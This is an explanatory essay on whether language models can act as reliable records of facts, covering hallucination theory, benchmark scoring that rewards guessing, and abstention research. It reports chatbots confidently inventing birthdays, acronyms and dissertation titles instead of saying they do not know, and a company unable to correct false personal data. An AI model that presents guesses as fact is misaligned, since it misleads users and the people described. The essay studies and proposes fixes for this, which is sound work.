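# Can a language model be trusted as a reliable record of facts?

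## What a record of facts must do, and how a language model stores facts

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and uses them to generate answers. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini around language models, and many people now ask a chatbot for facts they would once have looked up in a reference book, a database or a news report. Those older sources are records or collections of records, meaning fixed statements of facts that readers can trace to a source, that somebody can correct, and that everyone consults in the same form. A chatbot composes a new answer each time someone asks a question. Whether such an answer can serve as a record depends only partly on how often it is true, as the simple example of a person's date of birth shows.

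### One date of birth, four places to ask

In England, somebody, usually a parent, signs each birth entry in the civil register. East Sussex County Council tells parents that their signature confirms the entry is accurate, and that the entry then becomes the legal record, which only a statutory process can change. That process covers only information that was wrong at registration, not later changes in circumstances. According to the British government's guidance, *Correct a birth registration*, the original words stay in the register, and a note in the margin gives the right information and the date of the correction. Every later full certificate includes the note, so it shows the history of any mistake.

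A printed encyclopedia gives the date only if the person is well known enough to have an article. Every copy of the edition gives the same date, and the publisher is responsible for it. If the date is wrong, the error stays until a new edition comes out, and owners of the old one may never learn of the correction.

A search engine traditionally returned a list of pages, each with an address and often an author, and left the reader to decide which to believe. The list could change from week to week. Google now responds to searches with an AI summary, as the Communications of the ACM opinion article *In Large Language Models We Trust?* points out, so the search engine has partly become a chatbot.

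In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each model gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or the year right.

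Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tried to get such an error fixed after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. He confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that public figure. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. According to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by noyb, the campaign group that brought the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also failed to disclose what data it held on him or where the data came from. noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The group's list of cases, *Artificial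 Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026.

OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released better models, and a chatbot that searches the web may well find both birthdays today. OpenAI's reply to Schrems still matters because OpenAI had no line to annotate, whereas a registrar who learns of a wrong date knows which line to annotate.

### Five tests

These comparisons suggest what a reliable record of facts has to do. It should pass five tests:

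1. It is accurate. Its statements match the facts.
2. It is stable. Between one consultation and the next it stays the same, unless somebody has openly changed it.
3. It is traceable. A reader can find out where a statement came from: who made it, where and when.
4. It is correctable. When a statement turns out to be false, somebody can put it right for all readers, and not just for the one who complained.
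5. It is common. Everyone can consult the same version.

Most real sources pass some of these tests better than others. The encyclopedia does very well on stability and commonness but rather badly on correction. The register's accuracy depends on whoever signed it. A source can also pass one test and fail the rest. If a chatbot gives the right birthday by chance, its answer is accurate, but a reader can't trace it and has no reason to expect the same date tomorrow.

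ISO 15489, the international standard on records management (*Information and documentation*, 2016), lists four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. An authentic record is provably what it purports to be, made by the stated maker at the stated time. A reliable record represents the facts it attests to fully and accurately. The standard recommends that people with direct knowledge, or a system in routine use, make the record at the time of the event or soon after. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition, integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered, with any authorised addition marked and traceable, and useability means that people can locate, retrieve and present it in good time.

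The two lists overlap a good deal. Accuracy corresponds to the standard's reliability, traceability to its authenticity, and stability to its integrity. Archivists can check integrity mechanically with a checksum. Archives New Zealand's *Key definitions* describes this as a string of letters and numbers that a computer derives from a file as its fingerprint. If a later checksum doesn't match, the file has been altered. An addition can still leave a record's integrity intact, as the marginal note in the birth register does.

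Unlike the tests here, the ISO standard doesn't require a record to serve the public. It concerns evidence of an organisation's business, and an organisation can keep an excellent record without making it public. None of the standard's four characteristics requires that everyone can read the same version, or that a correction reaches everyone who relied on the mistake. The fourth and fifth tests cover these requirements, and they draw more on public registers and reference works than on archives.

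By the archival list, a saved and dated transcript of a chatbot's answer can be authentic and have perfect integrity. But it documents only that a program produced certain words on a certain day. This is useful in a dispute about the chatbot, but it is poor evidence for facts stated in the answer, such as a person's birthday. ISO is developing another standard, on records management in AI-enabled business, and its scope includes AI-generated records.

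### From training text to an answer

To see how the tests apply to a language model, one has to know roughly what happens between the question and the answer.

A model consists mostly of weights, which are adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each point in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this step over an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining does not mark sentences as true or false, so it favors true ones only to the extent that they are common in the text.

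The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. In the notation of Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$,

$$p(w) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1).$$

When a user puts a question, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

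$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The program then samples, meaning it picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more probable, and near zero the program in effect always picks the most probable token.

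Petroni and colleagues published some of these probabilities for BERT, a 2018 model from Google. BERT fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, but the arithmetic is the same. When the blank was the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, their figures work out to about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna. Florence is correct. For the place where Adolphe Adam died, Paris had about 61% and London was next with 3%. Sampling would nearly always produce Paris rather than London for Adam, but the answer for Conti would vary among Italian cities. Lowering the temperature would make the answer about Conti consistent, but that answer might be Rome, which is wrong. (Temperature is not the only reason a chatbot's answers vary.) A user who sees only the finished sentence doesn't see any of these probabilities.

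After pretraining, developers train the model further on human judgments. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) mentions tens of thousands of workers who rate model outputs. Training on these ratings adjusts the weights to favour answers that people prefer, and it is much of the reason a model answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. It can also make models repeat common misconceptions less often, according to work cited by Kalai and colleagues. But a rater can reward an answer for being clear and confident without knowing whether it is true. Plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) survive this stage, and much of the reason is how developers score their models.

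The public uses language models through chatbots, which add hidden instructions from the company, a temperature setting, filters, often a web search tool, and sometimes a memory of the user's earlier conversations. The block on a name that OpenAI described in the Schrems case would be one such filter, and would leave the model's weights unchanged. The company can also replace the model with a newer one under the same product name. So "ChatGPT gave this date" is a less definite statement than "the 1911 edition gives this date", because it doesn't specify which model was used, what instructions it had, or whether the program searched for anything.

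### Facts without entries

A database stores a date of birth in the person's row, under the column for birth dates. An editor can change that cell without changing any other. A language model has no such cell. Its weights hold a fact only in the sense that, together, they make certain words probable after certain other words. Each fact is spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. Further training that corrects one answer can disturb others, and a new version of the model that gives the right date includes no record of the correction.

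Researchers once seriously proposed that language models might replace databases. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues observed that a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form "Dante, born in, Florence", takes a lot of work to set up and fill. A language model learns from text without anyone designing categories or labelling examples, and people can ask it about anything. Petroni and colleagues turned known facts into sentences with a blank and counted how often a model's first choice was right. On some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, the larger version of BERT scored 32%, close to the 34% of a system that extracted facts from text with generous help. BERT scored 74.5% on relations with a single answer in each direction, such as capitals and their countries.

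BERT got only 1.4% of 1,825 dates of birth right, less than the 1.9% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It got 16.1% of birthplaces right. Its wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city when the correct answer was a city, which makes them hard to spot.

The wording of the question mattered too. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on the same kind of test from 31.1% to 39.6% just by finding better phrasings, such as "Obama worked as a" instead of "Obama is a … by profession". Petroni and colleagues noted in their own defence that a database query also fails if it uses the wrong name for a relation. But the database then returns nothing, whereas the model fills the blank with something else. All these numbers come from old models. BERT had 340 million weights, well under a thousandth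 of DeepSeek-V3's count, so the 1.4% figure is not a guide to how current models perform. But current models still store facts in the same basic way.

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to market prices and government statistics, which seems a better comparison than a database. They describe all three as "lossy" summaries, which are incomplete and selective and do not allow the original information to be recovered. A price is useful to people who know nothing about how the goods were made, and by the same reasoning a model can be very useful as a summary of what people have written. They expect a model to be most accurate where its training text is most plentiful and least accurate on rare or new matters. Its answer should therefore be reliable for a head of state's birthday and doubtful for a computer scientist's, but readers cannot tell from the form of the answer which case applies.

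### The sceptical argument

One can use these materials to argue against relying on language models for facts. The argument's conclusion concerns society more than the individual user who gets a wrong date. In this argument, a "shared factual baseline" is the set of facts that people in a society accept and can expect one another to accept, so that they can argue about the rest.

- P1: A reliable record of facts must pass the five tests.
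- P2: A language model fails them.
- P3: People who rely on a language model for facts lose the means to notice when its answers are false or differ from what others receive.
- P4: If many people rely on such answers without noticing their faults, fewer facts remain that people accept and can expect others to accept.
- Conclusion: As reliance on language models spreads, the shared factual baseline erodes.

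Sceptics rarely state P4, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

To support P2, the sceptic can cite the birthdays and the claim by Farrell and colleagues that models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply sample text. The Communications of the ACM article gives the fullest defence of P3. A model cannot verify its own statements, so the user has to check them on the web. But much of what is on the web is incorrect and went into the training data, so a web page and a chatbot that agree may not be independent sources. The search page may also open with a summary written by another model.

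On P4, the same article uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that people everyone lies to end up believing nothing, rather than believing the lies. The conclusion could also follow if people keep believing what they are told but come to hold different beliefs, because each got a different answer and had no reason to doubt it. The two explanations call for different evidence, since the first predicts falling trust and the second predicts that trust stays high while beliefs diverge.

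A third possibility is that people come to share a false belief. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will fragment a culture or make it more uniform. If a few very similar models gave everyone the same wrong date, people would all believe it and could expect one another to believe it. The sceptic who predicts erosion therefore needs P2 to hold for the fifth test in particular, and evidence that a single user got a wrong birthday doesn't show whether it does.

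## What hallucination is and why training produces it

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Gibberish doesn't count, because readers notice it at once, and neither does a short story that the user asked for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

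### Hallucinations and other falsehoods

A liar believes a statement is false and makes it in order to deceive. Nobody has to establish either thing about a chatbot before calling its wrong birthday a hallucination, because the definition concerns only the statement and how the chatbot presents it. (Whether models are indifferent to truth is a separate charge.)

Errors that come from outdated facts, popular misconceptions or misread documents are harder to distinguish from hallucinations, because they are also plausible and false. But their causes differ from those of hallucinations, and so do the ways to fix them.

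| Falsehood | Example | Origin | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A chatbot gives 3 July for someone whose birthday its training text never mentioned | Nothing in the text settles the date | Abstain, or look the date up |
| Outdated fact | It names a minister who has since resigned | The text was true when somebody wrote it | Newer text |
| Popular error | It repeats a wrong birthday that many websites have copied | The text itself is false | Better sources |
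| Misread document | It receives a birth certificate and reports the date of registration as the date of birth | The document is right and the answer departs from it | Compare the answer with the document |

Researchers make similar distinctions. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list outdated and conflicting training text as causes of hallucination separate from the rarity of a fact. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions the user supplied. They also point out that models can give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions, not only by guessing at random. Asking again is therefore more likely to expose an invented birthday,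 which tends to change, than a common misconception, which may come back the same every time.

"Hallucination" in the narrow sense means the invented detail, and most of the theory below concerns it.

Suppose a chatbot has no information about a person's birthday, answers 12 May, and happens to be right. If a hallucination has to be false, this answer isn't one. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) would count it, because by its criterion a system hallucinates when it answers as if it had enough support while the evidence is weak or absent. Falsity is easier to check, since anyone who knows the birthday can do it, whereas hardly anyone can check what support a model had. But counting only false answers understates how often a model guesses. The difference is tiny for birthdays, where only one blind guess in 365 is true, and much larger for yes-or-no questions, where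 about half are.

The other case is a real quotation attributed to the wrong person. The words and the person are real, but the chatbot's claim that this person said them is false. This is a hallucination unless the chatbot picked up the misattribution from existing text, in which case it is a popular error. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* likewise counts inaccurate attribution as hallucination, and puts misinterpretation of a source in a separate category. A reader who searches for a misattributed quotation will find it and may not check who said it.

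### Why true text still leads to false answers

False training text leads to some false answers, but Kalai and colleagues claim that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They argue this by linking generating text to judging whether a given text is valid.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of plausible texts, split into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text is a finite sample from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that it generates something from $\mathcal{E}$:

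$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}).$$

Now imagine a sorting test. Half of the items are genuine texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without further training if one adds a simple rule: call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise call it an error. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

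$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

- $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is twice the sorting error. A model that sorts badly must generate badly, unless one of the other two terms is large.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ compares the number of valid texts with the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates.
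- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the cut-off, $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in genuine text.

The proof covers the two ways the rule can sort wrongly. First, the rule can accept an error as valid. The model generates that error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the error appears in the sorting test with only half of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the sorting error, which explains the factor of 2. Second, the rule can reject genuine texts because the model gives them too little probability. If much genuine text falls below the cut-off, a calibrated model must put about as much of its own probability there. The valid texts below the cut-off can't account for all of that probability,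 since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The model must therefore assign the rest to errors.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model always gives a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the rule rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

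All this depends on $\delta$ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make it so. If $\delta$ were not zero, the model could predict the training text better by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by some constant and rescaling the rest so that the total is still one. Training rewards better prediction, so it should already have made that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which its confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

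### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, one can estimate a model's minimum error rate from the training text. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words because spelling has rules, but birthdays have no rules to learn. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday instead of "cat" or "dog". No algorithm, however advanced, could learn to predict the birthdays from the pictures.

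The estimate uses an idea of Alan Turing's. Someone who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species seen only once, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, then about 20% of such statements in fresh text would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces dates for those people as often as genuine text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. So we should expect at least 20% of its birthday answers to be false after pretraining. The birthdays that appeared once only indicate how many are missing, and the model may get those ones right.

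Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of facts seen once, $N$ the number of training examples, and $m$ the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - r(N), \qquad r(N) = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For birthdays, $m$ is 364, so $2/m$ is about half a percentage point. The last term, $r(N)$, allows for chance in the sample. With a billion examples it also subtracts about half a point, but with a million it subtracts nearly 12. So for a perfectly calibrated model with a very large sample, "at least 20%" becomes "at least about 19%". Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get down to roughly this rate.

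The idea goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which shows that the bound holds separately for each type of fact. A model can therefore have a high minimum hallucination rate for birthdays but no minimum for capital cities, which training text mentions repeatedly. The later work extends the analysis to questions and the option of abstaining. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the result can be used to estimate hallucination rates from simple counts in the training data, if the model is calibrated well enough.

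Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A typical hallucination would list a real actor and a real film with a real director who didn't direct it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. The method worked in six of the eight set-ups tested, which included fine-tuned language models. These experiments are small and artificial, but they vary the two quantities in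 the theorem, and hallucination changes as predicted.

Rarity doesn't explain every error. Article references usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Other errors arise because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts correctly.

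### Why later training leaves guessing in place

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. But the DeepSeek-V3 model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday had gone through further training and had been told to answer only if it knew. Developers could have used that further training to teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often don't do this because of how the field scores its tests.

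Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would on average score 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that abstains would score 0.

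Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first. But when both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test because it declined more questions.

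The same researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Benchmarks can shape a model's weights because developers use scores to choose among data, training methods and finished models, and tend to keep whatever raises those scores. This explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't trace any particular model's guessing back to a benchmark, and other pressures also encourage guessing. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an open admission of ignorance. A company that trained on those users'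 ratings would reward guessing even if no benchmark did.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold $t$ of 50% gives a penalty $L$ of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$.

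Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answers and the threshold is 75%. On average, six out of ten such answers would be right, earning 6 points, and four would be wrong, losing 12. The net loss is 6 points, or 0.6 per answer, so the model would score higher by abstaining. Under ordinary marking, the same ten answers would earn 6 points.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (50%) | Penalty 3 (75%) | Penalty 9 (90%) |
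|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests should also state the penalty to the model. Otherwise, the model has to apply the same level of caution to every test, which will be wrong for some of them. They also argue that the established benchmarks should adopt stated penalties, since a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

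In early 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard seemed to make performance worse. Gemini's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%, although it also made fewer errors. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (When there was no penalty, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) The experiment supports the claim that visible penalties reward caution, but it also shows that stating a penalty is not enough to make models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

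Terven and colleagues tested whether training could close that gap. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, according to the same principle, with thresholds written into the questions. Reinforcement learning on the model itself brought no consistent gain. A separately trained selector, which judged each answer and decided whether to release it, did better. On one set of trivia questions, it released answers to 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On another set, the selector still scored worse than if it had released no answers. Each training run used only 504 questions, so the failure of reinforcement learning here is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. But a scoring rule can only reward accurate estimates of the chance of being right, not supply them.

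Tests also differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. For example, someone settling a pub argument and someone filling in a visa form may type the same question about a birthday.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that it is. The best known is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, and its argument is short:

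1. List every model in some class that a computer could enumerate, at every stage of its training: $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on.
2. List every possible question: $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on.
3. Define the "true" answer to question $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ answers.
4. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

If the true answer to $s_i$ differs from the answers of all the models up to $h_i$, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The reasoning is valid for any architecture and any amount of data, but it rests on three assumptions. The truth in this proof is an artificial function that Xu and colleagues build to contradict the models, whereas people's birthdays don't depend on what models answer. The proof also assumes that the list of questions is infinite and that each question has exactly one correct output, so even "I don't know"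 counts as a hallucination.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), despite its title, argues against calling every error a hallucination and notes that a model could avoid many of the "inevitable" errors by saying "I don't know". It also reports a proof that, with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of hallucinating can become arbitrarily small, even if the model errs on infinitely many inputs. This is possible because those inputs can still be a negligible share of the questions people ask.

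Mohsin and colleagues make the broadest claim, that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Besides the argument above, they use the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But their theorem allows the model to output only 0 or 1, so it can't refuse to answer. They say refusal reveals incompleteness, which is true, but a reference book can be incomplete without being false. They also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts. This too limits what a model can know, but implies falsehoods only if the model has to answer anyway.

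Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out because abstaining doesn't count as an error. Their own bound doesn't rule it out either, because the program isn't calibrated to ordinary text. In the single-birthday example, a model that always abstains puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the genuine text, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound drops below zero. A database also removes the dependence on how often a fact appeared in training, since it needs to hold each birthday only once.

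The counterexample would not be very useful as a chatbot, and Imamura shows how much abstention can limit a program in the worst case. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement it can refute. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can settle. Imamura stresses that this worst-case result doesn't show how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to birthdays, because there are finitely many people and a long enough table could list all their birthdays.

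So a calibrated pretrained model will inevitably hallucinate when asked about arbitrary facts that were not in its training data, and any system that must answer every question will make some errors. Neither result shows that a chatbot must state falsehoods if it can abstain or look things up. Searching doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing convincing.

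### How a model commits to an answer

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs something internal that distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have nothing like this. According to the paper, they can't distinguish a weak pattern from missing information, no internal state corresponds to "I do not know", and abstention is a learned phrase that they produce when the context resembles earlier cues for it. If this is right, changing the incentives would achieve little.

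Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions, including reading exercises from which the necessary information was missing. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the likeliest word that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest word that would begin an abstention:

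$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x).$$

When this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched the models' behavior in 97.6% of cases. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the model leaned towards answering them.

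To find which parts of the network were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable strength setting. They tuned the settings to widen the difference between the two kinds of question, then pushed all the settings up or all of them down. Components whose settings resisted this push mattered to the decision to answer or abstain, and they made up about 5% of components in the median model. Those that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, where their effects add up, while those that promote abstaining mostly act later, and often too weakly to reverse the lean towards an answer. Strengthening the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but strengthening the abstention-promoting components even a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

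A small additional network that read only these components decided correctly in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points better than the models' own margin. It cut the rate of unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore held usable information that their answers didn't reflect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a model corresponds to its ignorance. The network might only have learned to recognise the style of unanswerable questions, but this is less likely because it also improved decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

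An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues complicates the account of early commitment and late correction. When they removed the answer-promoting components, the models answered more often and became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, so these components do more than push towards an answer. The study also covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. It didn't test whether the same components govern guesses like DeepSeek-V3's about Kalai's birthday, where an answer exists but the model didn't have it.

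## Knowing a fact, guessing, and declining to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthdays of 100 people. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 10. Three percentages describe this result, and they are easy to confuse:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here 60%.
- Precision is the share of the answers it gives that are correct, here 60 out of 90, or 67%.
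- The guessing rate looks only at questions the model fails to get right. It is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, here 30 out of 40, or 75%.

A reader who has been given a birthday by the model needs to know the model's precision, which is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Accuracy is less useful here because it also counts questions the model declined, and the model answered this one. The guessing rate covers only questions the model didn't get right, and the reader doesn't yet know whether this is one of them.

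Many reports call the guessing rate the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading model, an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which it defined as wrong answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model failed to get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions and its precision was about 57%.

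### The AA-Omniscience test

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Another asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place.

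The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). For the coal coke, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

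Precision isn't among them, but anyone can work it out, because accuracy minus the net score gives the percentage of questions answered wrongly.

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Few people would accept a reference book that included entries only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The score also has an odd zero point, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

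Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models, then added new questions and corrected some existing ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The company's overall ranking of models now gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to avoiding wrong guesses, so developers who care about that ranking have some reason to teach a model to decline to answer.

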